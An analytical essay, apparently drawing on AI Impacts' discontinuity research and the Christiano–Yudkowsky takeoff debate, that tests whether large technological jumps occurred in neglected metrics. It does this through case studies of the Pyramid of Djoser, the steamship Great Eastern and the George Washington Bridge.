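# Whether large jumps in technology came in measures that few people were trying to improve

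## What AI Impacts counted as a discontinuity, and why neglect might explain it

A discontinuity in technological progress is an advance that arrives all at once and far ahead of the previous trend. Most technologies improve gradually. The record for the longest bridge span, for example, usually rises by small amounts, so anyone with the past figures can roughly predict where it will be in ten years. In rare cases, a new record is so far above the trend that progress at the old pace would have taken a century or more to reach it.

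AI Impacts is a research project that, according to Discover, was founded by people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. Between 2015 and 2020 it looked for discontinuities in the history of technology to learn whether artificial intelligence is likely to improve in an abrupt jump. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, explained why this matters in practice in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015). Forecasters can extrapolate from present rates of progress if AI advances gradually, but they can learn much less from those rates if it advances in leaps.

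The search found ten clear jumps of more than a century's progress in metrics, which are single numbers used to track a technology's performance. One proposed explanation for why those metrics jumped when others did not is neglect. A metric is neglected if few organisations are trying to improve it and they spend little money on it. If nobody has been trying very hard, the easy improvements are still available, and the first person to make a serious attempt can make many of them at once, whereas in a crowded field rivals would have made them one by one.

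### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The cases come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group revised until April 2020. It measures jumps in years. For each new record, AI Impacts calculated how long the same gain would have taken at the old pace, then subtracted the time that had actually passed.

The group's own example goes like this. Five years ago the best value was 600 units, and it had been rising by two units a year. Now somebody reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, and at two units a year that is 100 years of progress. Five years have gone by since the last record, so the new one is 95 years early. As a formula:

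discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

or (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95.

Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula would give zero if the record had stood at 600 for a hundred years before somebody reached 800. The gain would be the same, but the new record would only have caught up with the old trend line. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explicitly excludes a long standstill followed by a catch-up.

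The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the "earlier yearly rate", which took judgement to choose. The researchers treated the earlier values as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. They then picked the stretch of data that seemed to belong together and took the average pace from its first point to its last, rather than fitting a line through all the points. The choice of curve changes the result. If the 600 units had been growing exponentially by a third of one per cent a year, which is also two units a year at that level, the climb to 800 would equal about 86 years of growth, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81.

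When progress on a metric sped up, AI Impacts waited for two fast data points in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. Two jumps in quick succession could therefore both count as discontinuities, because AI Impacts still compared the second with the slow years before the first.

A jump worth between 10 and 100 years of progress is a moderate discontinuity, and one worth at least 100 years is a large one. The 95-year example is therefore moderate.

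A large jump is less convincing when the earlier records are few or scattered. Estimates of book production, for example, come only once every fifty or hundred years, so a new one can be a century ahead of the best guess without surprising anybody. A researcher therefore also judged whether each discontinuity lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the prior trend, meaning the earlier record values and the line or curve fitted to them. AI Impacts called the discontinuities that passed this test "robust". Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says that these judgments are her own, and that she would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the events on the final list, but would be surprised if it changed more than three.

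### The ten events

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from ship sizes to chess programs. It found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, from 63 separate events. Of the 88, 39 were large, and AI Impacts judged 14 of those to be robust. That judgement removed nearly two thirds of the large discontinuities, so the final list depends on it at least as much as on the formula.

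Ten events produced those 14.

| Event | Year | Metric that jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
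| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
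| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can break several records. The pyramid counts three times, under three definitions of the tallest structure. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for its displacement and for an old measure of cargo capacity. The flight also counts twice.

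Figures such as 2,085 years look more exact than they are, because they come from dividing by a very slow earlier rate of progress. A 10% error in that rate would change the 2,085 figure by about 200 years. The first cable still counts as a large jump, but a ranking of the ten events by these numbers would be unreliable.

The 38 trends are also not a fair sample of technology, because AI Impacts picked them for looking likely to jump. It therefore treats its counts as a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, and paying for good suggestions, with bounties that Discover reported as $50 to $500. About fifty suggestions were still pending when the group wrote up its method.

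When choosing metrics, AI Impacts left out those "very far from anyone's concern", such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it reasoned that they would jump often and for dull reasons. This was a sensible way to keep the catalogue interesting, but it means that the researchers assumed a mild form of the neglect claim from the start and left the most neglected metrics off the list. The remaining metrics range from ones that somebody cared about a little to ones that whole industries or governments cared about a great deal.

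### The claim that crowded fields move smoothly

The neglect claim comes from a written debate in September 2021 among Paul Christiano, Ngo and colleagues about whether AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano, an AI researcher who thought gradual arrival more likely, based his argument on two beliefs about technology in general. The first was that it usually takes a lot of work to achieve anything, which he called a strong empirical fact. The second was that more people are usually already at work where the returns are bigger, which he called a slightly less strong fact about sociology.

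An obviously valuable goal draws many people, who try many approaches. The more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot more work. So in fields with heavy spending and large effects, most progress is gradual by most measures. Christiano thought this pattern was extremely strong in big industries such as semiconductors. Because the claim is about tendencies, a single jump in a crowded field would not refute it, but several such jumps in a list of ten should make anyone who holds it less confident.

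The participants applied the idea to the Wright brothers. Christiano argued that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely connected with how few people were working on it. In his view, two brothers could get far ahead of everyone else because their invention was, at first, worth little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent in the debate, summarized Christiano's position as being that there could be a secret for the brothers to find only because the industry was tiny and the invention had almost no direct value.

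Rohin Shah, another participant, expected that the more effort people were putting into something, the less likely a discontinuity would be, because they would already have made more of the easy gains. He meant effort to improve the metric itself. The amount of petroleum in use could shoot up whenever oil replaced a worse fuel, but this would not trouble him, because people wanted to heat their homes and travel, and hardly anybody had been trying to maximise petroleum use.

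Christiano had also made this second point earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him on the step from chimpanzees to humans. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproductive success and not for doing science, so the ability to do science could change very fast once it became advantageous. He said the same of technology, where features "that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". The blog illustrates this with a company that keeps designing better products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight.

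That company may have thousands of engineers and a vast budget, yet its sales figure was still neglected. "Neglected" can mean that few people are working in the area at all, or that many people are working there but pursuing something else, so the metric rises only as a by-product. A metric of the second kind can belong to a crowded industry, which is one reason people dispute where a "field" ends.

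Grace had already raised this question about the historical record in April 2020, but left it open. She hoped somebody would check, among other things, whether trends jump less "when more effort is going more directly into maximizing them". This combines two conditions, the amount of effort and how directly it is aimed at the trend, and an answer about one doesn't necessarily settle the other.

### Objections to it

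Yudkowsky accepted that progress often takes much work, sometimes by 20 or even 200 people, but denied that this settles the matter. He replied that a core research group often stops getting better when it grows past about 50 people, and that there is not always an earlier, weaker device that could do much of the same job. If he is right, adding people to a field would not necessarily break its progress into small steps.

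Rob Bensinger, also arguing against Christiano, made the point that seems hardest to answer, which is that investors and engineers can use up the opportunities they know about but can't exploit physics that nobody has discovered. His example in Christiano and colleagues' discussion was the atomic bomb. Physics determined how big the explosion is and that a bomb needs rare materials and a large engineering project, regardless of how many people had been improving chemical explosives. On this view, the size of a jump depends mainly on physics rather than on how much competition there was.

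Shah agreed that the record of ordinary inventions deserves less trust when a technology rests on totally new physics. But he added that many new technologies do not, and that for those the record is a reasonable place to start. Richard Ngo, another participant, thought history could still help show how often people make great leaps of insight, which is a separate question about human effort that the laws of physics do not settle.

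Cause and effect may also run the other way, with the kind of progress a technology offers determining how many people work on it. A technology that offers hundreds of small, profitable improvements will attract hundreds of firms, since each can make money from its share, while one that offers a single enormous improvement after years of fruitless work will attract only a few very dedicated people. Progress would then be smooth in crowded fields and jumpy in neglected ones, as Christiano expects, even if crowding did nothing to make it smoother. Ten historical cases cannot fully separate this explanation from the neglect claim, but they can at least show whether crowding and smooth progress go together.

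### How effort could change the size of a jump

Suppose many firms are working on a metric and together produce ten advances a year, each worth 1% of the metric's starting value. The metric then rises by 10% of that value a year. If one firm has an unusually good idea that adds 10% on its own, that idea is worth one year of progress and would hardly show on a graph of the metric.

Suppose instead that one enthusiast works on the metric and makes a single 1% advance every ten years. The pace is a tenth of one per cent a year. The same idea, worth the same 10%, is now worth a hundred years of progress. (Because AI Impacts subtracts the waiting time, an idea that came ten years after the last advance would score 90 years. An idea worth 11% would score exactly 100 and count as large.)

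The idea was equally good in both cases, and only the earlier rate of progress differed. AI Impacts divides the size of a jump by that earlier rate, which tends to be low for a metric that few people are trying to improve. Part of any link between neglect and large discontinuities therefore comes from the calculation itself. Neglected metrics could jump by more years of progress than metrics that many people work on, even if neglect had left no easy gains to find.

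When few people are trying to improve a measure, easy gains can accumulate until one serious attempt produces a large jump. Suppose a record stands at 100 units, and better materials and methods, developed for other purposes, raise what a determined builder could achieve by one unit a year. Nobody tries very hard, so the record rises by only a tenth of a unit a year. After twenty years the record is 102, but a serious attempt could reach 120. That attempt would gain 18 units, or 180 years of progress at the old rate, without any new invention. If many people were trying to beat the record, the gap would stay small because someone would use each improvement soon after it became available.

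Slow progress on a metric does not show that it was neglected. Progress may be slow because nobody is trying to improve the metric, or because hundreds of well-paid people are trying and the problem is hard. The two graphs can look identical, and on either one a lucky idea would produce a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about who was working on the metric and what they spent.

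### Five questions for each jump

For any of the ten events, that evidence comes down to five questions:

1. How many people or organisations were pushing the prior trend?
2. How much were they spending on it?
3. Was the metric their aim, or a by-product of something else they wanted?
4. Did the jump come from inside or from outside?
5. How much did the jump itself cost?

Neglect, in its plain sense, depends on how many actors were trying to improve a measure and how much they spent. Both numbers are necessary, because a single government can outspend a hundred workshops.

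Asking what people were trying to improve identifies cases like the company without a sales department. AI Impacts made a similar distinction when it sorted its metrics into features, which are only one desirable quality of a thing, and performance proxies, which come close to measuring the purpose of the activity. It found more jumps among the features. The two distinctions are not quite the same, because a building's height is only a feature, yet its owner may be spending a fortune to make it the tallest in the world.

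An inside jump comes from the people or methods behind the prior trend, while an outside jump comes from a different technology or community. If shipbuilders had spent a century making ships faster and the telegraph then carried messages faster than any ship, the jump would have come despite the shipbuilders' efforts. They may already have made every easy improvement to ships. Neglect could still explain the jump, but only if few people had been working on the telegraph.

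The neglect claim concerns how much effort was going into a field before a jump, not how much was spent on the jump itself. Confusing the two can reverse what a case appears to show. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and presumes that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. Anyone who looked only at the total would class the atomic bomb as a heavily funded technology, but the total is almost no guide to how hard people were working to improve explosives in 1935. Conversely, a low-budget project may leap ahead in a field where rivals have spent heavily for decades. Its small budget would look like neglect, even though the case is evidence against the claim.

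The cost of the jump also helps show why a neglected metric moved. A field might spend $1 million a year and improve a metric by 1% a year, until a government spends $100 million at once and doubles it. That is a hundred years of progress at the old pace, and the field was neglected, but the government still paid $1 million for each 1%. The jump came from the size of the spending rather than from easy gains. If the doubling had cost only $2 million, there would have been easy gains, and the claim in its original form would be well supported.

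## The Pyramid of Djoser and the steamship Great Eastern

Like the George Washington Bridge, the Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern* broke records for the size of a single object. The pyramid, in Egypt, was nearly five times as tall as any earlier structure on record, and the *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship, had almost six times the tonnage of any earlier ship. The two jumps were proportionally similar, but the pyramid's equals about 9,000 years of progress at the earlier rate and the ship's about 400, because record heights had been rising far more slowly than record ship sizes. The two cases also differ in how many people had been building large things beforehand, and why.

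### Height records before Djoser

The record includes only three structures before the Pyramid of Djoser. Their heights come from *History of the world's tallest structures*, a copy of a Wikipedia list.

| Structure | Date | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Göbekli Tepe, Turkey | about 9500 BC | 5 to 6 |
| Tower of Jericho, West Bank | about 8000 BC | 8.5 |
| Anu Ziggurat, Iraq | about 4000 BC | 13 |
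| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | 62.5 |
| Meidum Pyramid, Egypt | about 2610 BC | 91.65 |
| Tallest Egyptian pyramid | about a century after Djoser | 146.5 |

In the almost seven thousand years between Göbekli Tepe and the Pyramid of Djoser, the height record rose from about 5 metres to 13. Five pyramids then broke it in succession within about a century.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Pyramid of Djoser about 9,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, and a short calculation roughly agrees. Growth from 5.5 metres to 13 over 5,500 years is about 0.016% a year. At that rate, going from 13 metres to the pyramid's 62.5 would take about 10,000 years. The pyramid came 1,350 years after the ziggurat, so it was roughly 8,700 years early.

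Three points are a poor basis for a trend, and one of them, the height of the Anu Ziggurat, is doubtful. The ziggurat was a flat platform with a temple on top, and Grace noticed that the temple looks about as tall as the platform. If the true height with the temple was 26 metres, the same calculation gives a jump of about 1,750 years, which is a fifth of the published figure but still very large.

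Archaeologists might also find a taller structure that is missing from the list. To bring the jump below 100 years, it would have to be about 59 metres tall, nearly the height of the pyramid, and date from around 2700 BC. AI Impacts therefore seems right that the early jumps hardly depend on the list being complete.

The claim that height was a neglected metric is less secure than the claim that it jumped, because much weaker evidence could overturn it. A dozen lost towers of 12 metres would not change the jump, but they would show that people had been trying to build high. Mud brick and timber do not last well. At Abydos, the burial ground of Egypt's first kings, only one of the great royal enclosures still stands, and the others are buried remains. Any count of ancient builders therefore includes only those whose work survived.

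### From mud-brick tombs to a stone pyramid

Egyptian kings had been building elaborate tombs for about 250 years before Djoser, but the tombs were not tall. The burial chambers at Abydos were underground. According to the Penn Museum, archaeologists once thought that mounds of sand and gravel, perhaps 2.4 to 3 metres high, had covered them. Werner Kaiser and Günter Dreyer later excavated the site again and concluded that the supposed remains of these mounds belonged to mounds below the surface. Dreyer still believed that something had stood above ground, but had found no trace of it.

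The tombs did grow in area. Another Penn Museum article gives about 384 square metres for the tomb of Qaa, at the end of the First Dynasty, and over 1,000 for that of Khasekhemwy, the last king of the Second. These kings put increasing resources into their burials but did not use them to build higher.

Each king with a tomb at Abydos also built a walled enclosure nearby for his funeral cult. Khasekhemwy's was the largest, at 1.07 hectares, according to Hierakonpolis Online's *The ceremonial enclosure of Khasekhemwy*. Its main walls are 5 metres thick and rose to about 11 metres. According to Adams and Doyon's account of the site's conservation, Djoser's builders copied many elements of its design in stone. The walls were nearly as high as the 13-metre ziggurat, but they surrounded an open space, and nothing about them suggests that the builders were trying to set a height record.

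Khasekhemwy probably built a second, far larger enclosure of stone at Saqqara, near the capital, Memphis. Wilkinson (2014), in *Dynasties 2 and 3*, argues that with this precedent, Djoser's monument required a smaller leap of imagination, organisation and technology than scholars used to think. Its scale, its extensive use of stone and the visible pyramid over the burial chamber were still new.

Djoser's tomb also started out low. The Egyptologist Jean-Philippe Lauer writes in *The Step Pyramid Precinct of King Djoser* that Imhotep, the king's architect, first built a mastaba, a flat-topped rectangular tomb, 63 metres square and about 8 metres high. It was about 2 metres lower than the wall around the site, so people in Memphis could see the wall but not the tomb. If Imhotep had stopped there, the ziggurat would still have been the tallest structure on record.

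Imhotep then enlarged the mastaba and built a four-stepped monument over it. In a final change of plan, he raised it to six steps and a height of nearly 60 metres. Lauer explains the steps as a stairway by which the king's soul could climb to the stars and the sun. The pyramid was also visible from a great distance and became the focal point of the complex. Height was useful for religion and display, but apparently became so only after building had begun.

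### Who had been competing on height

Nobody had been competing, in any ordinary sense, to build the tallest structure. The three earlier record holders were built in different regions, thousands of years apart. Their builders may well have cared about height to some degree. The World Economic Forum (2019) reports a suggestion that the Jericho tower was meant to inspire awe and draw people into communal life, and says that the Anu Ziggurat, visible from far off, symbolised Uruk's political power. But a builder in Uruk could not have been trying to beat Jericho's 8.5 metres, since that tower was already about 4,000 years old.

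Only the king could commission such a building in Egypt, so there was one possible customer at a time. Wilkinson describes a society run by and for a small circle of the king's relatives and followers, with the treasury as the most important department of government. The state took a regular census of the country's wealth, sent out mining expeditions and traded for timber with Byblos, on the Lebanese coast. It spent much of the proceeds on royal monuments. Kings before Djoser put their great wealth into floor area, underground rooms and long walls.

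Height was therefore a neglected metric, and in earlier Egyptian tombs it was barely even a by-product. The jump came from inside the Egyptian tradition of royal tombs, but from outside the line that runs through Jericho and Uruk, which had no continuous community behind it.

The cost of the jump is harder to interpret. No accounts survive, but volume gives a rough idea. The first mastaba contained about 32,000 cubic metres and the finished pyramid about 330,000, so Djoser used around ten times as much material to get about seven times the height. The jump therefore looks like the result of using more labour and stone. But Khasekhemwy had commanded similar resources one reign earlier and had used them on enclosures at three separate sites. If the technical leap was as modest as Wilkinson thinks, Khasekhemwy could probably have built a much taller monument had he wanted one. That fits the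 neglect claim well, because a king's budget was enough for a large gain in height and nobody had used one that way.

A tall pyramid required a long reign as well as wealth, and the next two pyramids after Djoser's were never finished. His successor Sekhemkhet planned one about 70 metres tall beside Djoser's, but it never rose much above the ground. Scholars attribute the second to a king named Khaba, though on thin evidence. Wilkinson infers that none of Djoser's first three successors reigned for more than ten years.

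### Height records after the pyramids

The race among the pyramid builders was brief. Grace notes that no structure was taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, and none was more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

That lull makes later jumps look huge. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, more than Djoser, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time. The second series has many more records between 1311 and 1889 because it includes cathedral spires that became the tallest after taller ones were damaged. These two reasonable definitions of "tallest" give results that differ almost two-hundredfold, and Grace left the tower off the list of ten large, robust jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser was about 9,000 years ahead under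 either definition.

In the twentieth century, new height records came much more often and the jumps shrank. AI Impacts puts the jump at 19 years of progress at the earlier rate for the Empire State Building in 1931, 20 years for a television mast in North Dakota in 1963 and about 30 for the Burj Khalifa in 2009, counting freestanding structures. This fits the claim that large jumps come in neglected measures, since builders were now competing on height. But the jumps would have shrunk anyway, because the earlier rate was now higher and the same gain in height equalled fewer years of progress.

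### Why Brunel built so large a ship

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and the shipbuilder John Scott Russell built the *Great Eastern*, which was launched in 1858. It was 692 feet (211 metres) long and 82 feet wide. The largest ship three years earlier, the Atlantic liner *Persia*, was 398 feet long and 45 feet wide. The *Great Eastern* was less than twice as long and less than twice as wide, but its tonnage was nearly six times as great because tonnage depends on all the dimensions together.

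Brunel wanted a ship large enough to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without taking on more coal. Doubling a ship's length, breadth and depth gives it eight times the room for coal but only four times the surface dragging through the water, so it can go further before the coal runs out. A ship only 10% larger than the *Persia* would not have had the range for the voyage. This may be the main reason the record rose in one leap instead of several steps.

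Private investors bore the risk of the Great Eastern. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the Great Steamship Company as the owner when the ship was completed in 1860. The company had expected the first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000 against overheads of $72,000. Interest on the company's debts was $5,000 a day.

The ship never served the Far East route that justified its size. Grace quotes the historian of technology Angus Buchanan, who explains that there was never enough traffic on that route. The owners put the ship on the Atlantic instead, where it could not match the speed and performance of its competitors. It never filled its cargo holds, and after years of losses the company sold it in 1864 to a buyer that used it to lay telegraph cables.

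The Great Eastern's size also made it hard to repair. When a rock tore an 83-foot hole in its outer hull, no dry dock in the United States could hold the ship. An explosion on its maiden voyage had already killed six people, although that had more to do with the engines than with the ship's size.

### Who else was building large ships

Many people were working to increase the size of ships in the 1840s and 1850s, which was not true of the height of buildings in Djoser's time. The British and French navies were building ever larger warships, and several companies were running steamships across the Atlantic.

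The navies came close to aiming for size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) explains that fleets fought in long lines, firing at each other until one side gave up, and that a larger ship carried more guns and was harder to sink. Britain and France, two of the richest states in the world, were in an arms race. The Royal Navy's largest ship was the *Queen* in 1839, at 3,104 tons, and the *Duke of Wellington* in 1852, at 3,759. Workers cut the *Duke of Wellington* apart during construction and lengthened it by 30 feet to fit steam engines, under a crash programme the navy announced in December 1851. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship in 1859, and Britain answered with the *Warrior* in 1860, at 6,039 tons.

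Size was more of a by-product for the Atlantic lines, which made money by carrying passengers and competed for a title given to the fastest liner. A bigger ship could help with both, but only if the company could fill it.

Wood limited the size of warships. The frigates *Mersey* and *Orlando*, about 335 feet long, were the longest wooden warships Britain built, and the strain opened the seams of their hulls. The largest wooden battleships needed iron straps inside to hold them together. Iron hulls removed this limit, and the *Persia* already had one in 1855. So for at least a few years before the *Great Eastern*, shipbuilders had a material that allowed far larger ships than anybody was ordering. AI Impacts suggests iron also explains the *Warrior*, which was 77 years ahead of the navy's trend.

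The *Great Eastern* was in this sense an inside jump. Its builders came from the shipping industry and used iron plates, steam engines, paddles, a screw propeller and sails, all of which other builders also used. The double hull was new, and the internal structure was unusual for its time. The investors paid for a great deal of iron and some new engineering, but not for a new kind of technology.

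### Four hundred years or eleven

AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships of the line, the big-gun warships that fought in lines of battle. This stand-in would mislead if other ships had been growing much faster. But the *Persia*, the largest ship in the world in 1855, was only about 4% larger than the largest ship of the line. Since the size record for all ships was never below the navy's and was only slightly above it in 1855, it cannot have risen much faster on average up to then.

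The tonnage figures use builder's old measurement, an old British measure that estimates a ship's capacity from its length and width. By this measure, the *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons. The navy's record had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, the sixfold increase to the *Great Eastern* would take about 419 years. Subtracting the three years since the last record gives 416 years, the figure AI Impacts reports. Its figure using displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, is 407 years.

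However, the average since 1637 understates how fast ships had been growing in recent decades. From 1804 to 1855 the navy's record rose by about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the jump is worth about 214 years of progress. This is half the size implied by the longer average, but it is still a large discontinuity.

A curve that allows for the acceleration reduces the jump much further. AI Impacts found that the navy's tonnage closely followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a definite date:

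tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. The formula says that 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls by the same amount every year. Multiplied by a trillion to make the numbers readable, that quantity was 284 in 1637 and 17.5 in 1855, a fall of about 1.2 a year. It would reach zero about 14 years later, in 1869, and zero corresponds to a ship of infinite size. The *Great Eastern* had a value of 0.08, which the curve would also have reached in about 1869. So the ship was 11 years early by tonnage, and 13 by displacement.

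We can learn very little about the ship from those small numbers. The curve reaches infinite size by 1869, so a ship a thousand times larger would also have been 11 years early, the highest possible score. The hyperbola also failed almost at once, since the navy's record was still only 8,946 tons in 1876.

So the hyperbola fits the past well but is useless as a forecast from the late 1850s on. It still shows that growth was speeding up, which is a good reason to prefer a figure like 214 years to 416. Grace wondered whether the forces behind the trend had pushed shipbuilders up the curve until they hit a new limit. For the *Great Eastern*, that limit seems to have been the number of customers.

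Brunel's own ships give a very different prior trend. The Great Ocean Liners lists his two earlier Atlantic steamers, the *Great Western* of 1838 and the *Great Britain* of 1845, at 1,340 and 3,270 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. That is growth of nearly 14% a year, which would have reached the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 tons at about the end of 1858. Two ships are far too few to establish a trend, and the rest of the Atlantic trade did not keep up this pace, as the *Persia* shows. But somebody who had been following Brunel, and not the Admiralty, would have been much less surprised by the *Great Eastern*'s size.

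### How long the ship kept its record

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the case separately, using the lengths of passenger ships. These are a reasonable alternative to warships because passenger ships were often the largest ships until the First World War. Sempere calls the *Great Eastern* a discontinuity of about 40 years because no ship was longer until the *Oceanic* in 1899.

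Sempere counted how long the rest of the industry took to catch up, whereas AI Impacts' 416 years is how long catching up would have taken at the industry's earlier pace. The numbers differ partly because ships grew much faster after 1858 than before, and partly because an increase in a ship's size is proportionally smaller in length than in tonnage. The record lasted 43 years by gross tonnage and 55 by passenger capacity. Sempere's second dataset, on large sailing vessels, shows a similar pattern before the *Great Eastern* but is less useful afterwards, because steamships had become longer than sailing ships.

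A New Zealand newspaper article archived in Papers Past also called the growth of ships "steady and sure, except where the Great Eastern exceeded it".

Sempere thinks Brunel's role may show how one person, by exploring or simply ignoring economic incentives, can cause a fairly large discontinuity. In his account, competition between the liner companies then prevented another, although ships kept growing. This agrees with the neglect claim for the later period, but it does not explain why the competition that already existed in the 1850s did not prevent the first discontinuity.

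### A crowded industry with little demand for size

If neglect means that few organisations work on a measure and little money is spent on it, the *Great Eastern* counts against the claim. Two navies and several shipping lines were already building large ships, and the navies had good reasons to want even larger ones. People from within the industry still made the jump in size.

The claim does better if we judge neglect by what the builders were trying to achieve. Shipowners wanted profitable voyages and admirals wanted guns, and beyond a certain point extra size helped with neither. Even in 1876, after the *Great Eastern* had shown how large an iron ship could be, the Royal Navy's largest ship had less than 40% of its tonnage. Shipbuilding was a busy industry, but because nobody needed the last 15,000 tons, ship size had built up the unused room for growth that is usually found in neglected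 metrics. Brunel used up that room with a single ship, built for a route that turned out to have too few passengers.

The two cases also differ in what happened after each jump. Djoser's pyramid had a taller successor within about 40 years and four within a century, so later kings evidently thought height was worth having. In the four decades after the *Great Eastern*, shipowners did not build a longer ship. They had not overlooked an opportunity before 1858, because most of them had probably judged correctly that a ship of that size would lose money.

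## The George Washington Bridge

The *Great Eastern* never found enough passengers, but many people wanted to cross the Hudson River between New Jersey and Manhattan. Cars and trucks sometimes waited five or six hours for a ferry, according to the political scientist Doig in *Politics and the Engineering Mind*. The George Washington Bridge opened in October 1931. Its main span, the stretch between two supports, is 3,500 feet (1,067 metres) long. The longest span until then was 1,850 feet.

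### Record spans before 1931

For almost fifty years the record had hardly moved.

| Bridge | Year | Type | Main span in feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niagara Clifton | 1869 | Suspension | 1,260 |
| Brooklyn, New York | 1883 | Suspension | 1,595.5 |
| Forth, Scotland | 1890 | Cantilever | 1,710 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1917 | Cantilever | 1,800 |
| Ambassador, Detroit | 1929 | Suspension | 1,850 |
| George Washington, New York | 1931 | Suspension | 3,500 |
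| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | Suspension | 4,200 |

The record rose by 16% in the 46 years between the Brooklyn and Ambassador bridges, and by 89% in the next two.

Cantilever bridges, whose arms reach out from their piers, held the record for longest span from 1890 to 1929. Progress was even slower among suspension bridges, whose decks hang from cables. In 1903, the Williamsburg Bridge in New York exceeded the Brooklyn Bridge's span by only 4.5 feet and, according to the magazine Invention & Technology, it remained the longest suspension bridge for 21 years. Progress then sped up, with the Bear Mountain Bridge, further up the Hudson, reaching 1,632 feet in 1924 and the Delaware River Bridge in Philadelphia reaching 1,750 feet in 1926.

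AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) puts the George Washington Bridge 132 years ahead of the trend. The group treated progress as linear, and its figure matches a straight line from the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, which had a 577-foot span in 1826, to the Ambassador Bridge. That line rises by 12.36 feet a year. AI Impacts gives the new span as 3,501 feet, so:

(3,501 − 1,850) ÷ 12.36 − 2 ≈ 132 years

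Other reasonable trend lines give very different answers. If spans had been growing by a constant percentage since 1826, about 1.1% a year, the jump would equal 54 years of progress and count as moderate. A straight line from the Forth Bridge to the Ambassador Bridge gives about 458 years. A trend based only on the burst of suspension bridges from 1924 to 1929 gives 36.

AI Impacts warns that its estimates of the jumps in bridge span are not very robust, because the record follows neither a straight line nor an exponential curve. It found four jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, the first in 1430, but Grace thought that only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of line with earlier bridges. That seems right, since even the lowest of these estimates puts it decades ahead of the trend. Whether it counts as a large jump depends on the curve used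 for that trend.

### Rival plans for crossing the Hudson

Engineers had been planning a span of this size for more than forty years. In 1888 the engineer Gustav Lindenthal designed a bridge to carry ten railway tracks from Hoboken to 23rd Street in Manhattan. The Pennsylvania Railroad liked the idea because its passengers had to change to ferries at the river, but it tried to bring in other railways and the plan stalled. Between 1908 and 1910 railway tunnels opened under the river instead.

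Columbia University Libraries' *The North River Bridge* explains that a suspension bridge would need a span of at least 3,000 feet to cross the river without a pier in the water. Charles MacDonald, chief engineer of a company that hoped to bridge the river, said that this was not feasible. New York's Chamber of Commerce wanted to prove him wrong and asked Washington Roebling, who had overseen the building of the Brooklyn Bridge, to testify, but he was too ill. Three US Army engineers, Raymond, Bixby and Burr, wrote a government report on how long such a span could be, *Maximum Span Practicable for Suspension Bridges* (1894). So in the 1890s, the leading engineers in the field were already arguing about a span nearly twice as long as the record.

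Lindenthal tried again in 1920 with a bridge that would land at 57th Street and carry 12 railway tracks and 20 road lanes. He estimated the cost at $180 million. Manhattan businesses feared the traffic, and the railways would not invest. Lindenthal kept enlarging the design until its cost reached about half a billion dollars.

Lindenthal's chief assistant was Othmar Ammann, a Swiss engineer who had wanted to bridge the Hudson since he first saw it from the New Jersey cliffs in 1904. Ammann urged Lindenthal to build a smaller bridge further north, for cars and light rail only. In Doig's account, Lindenthal rebuked Ammann for timidity and said that he was looking a thousand years ahead. Ammann left in 1923 and spent two years without pay designing his own bridge, from Fort Lee in New Jersey to 179th Street, and persuading local politicians and business groups to support it.

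Most of Ammann's competitors wanted tunnels. Two state commissions had begun the Holland Tunnel in 1920, and their members were considering several more tunnels. Private investors were interested in tunnels at 125th Street, 110th Street and 40th Street. Ammann feared that a series of tunnels would leave no need for a bridge.

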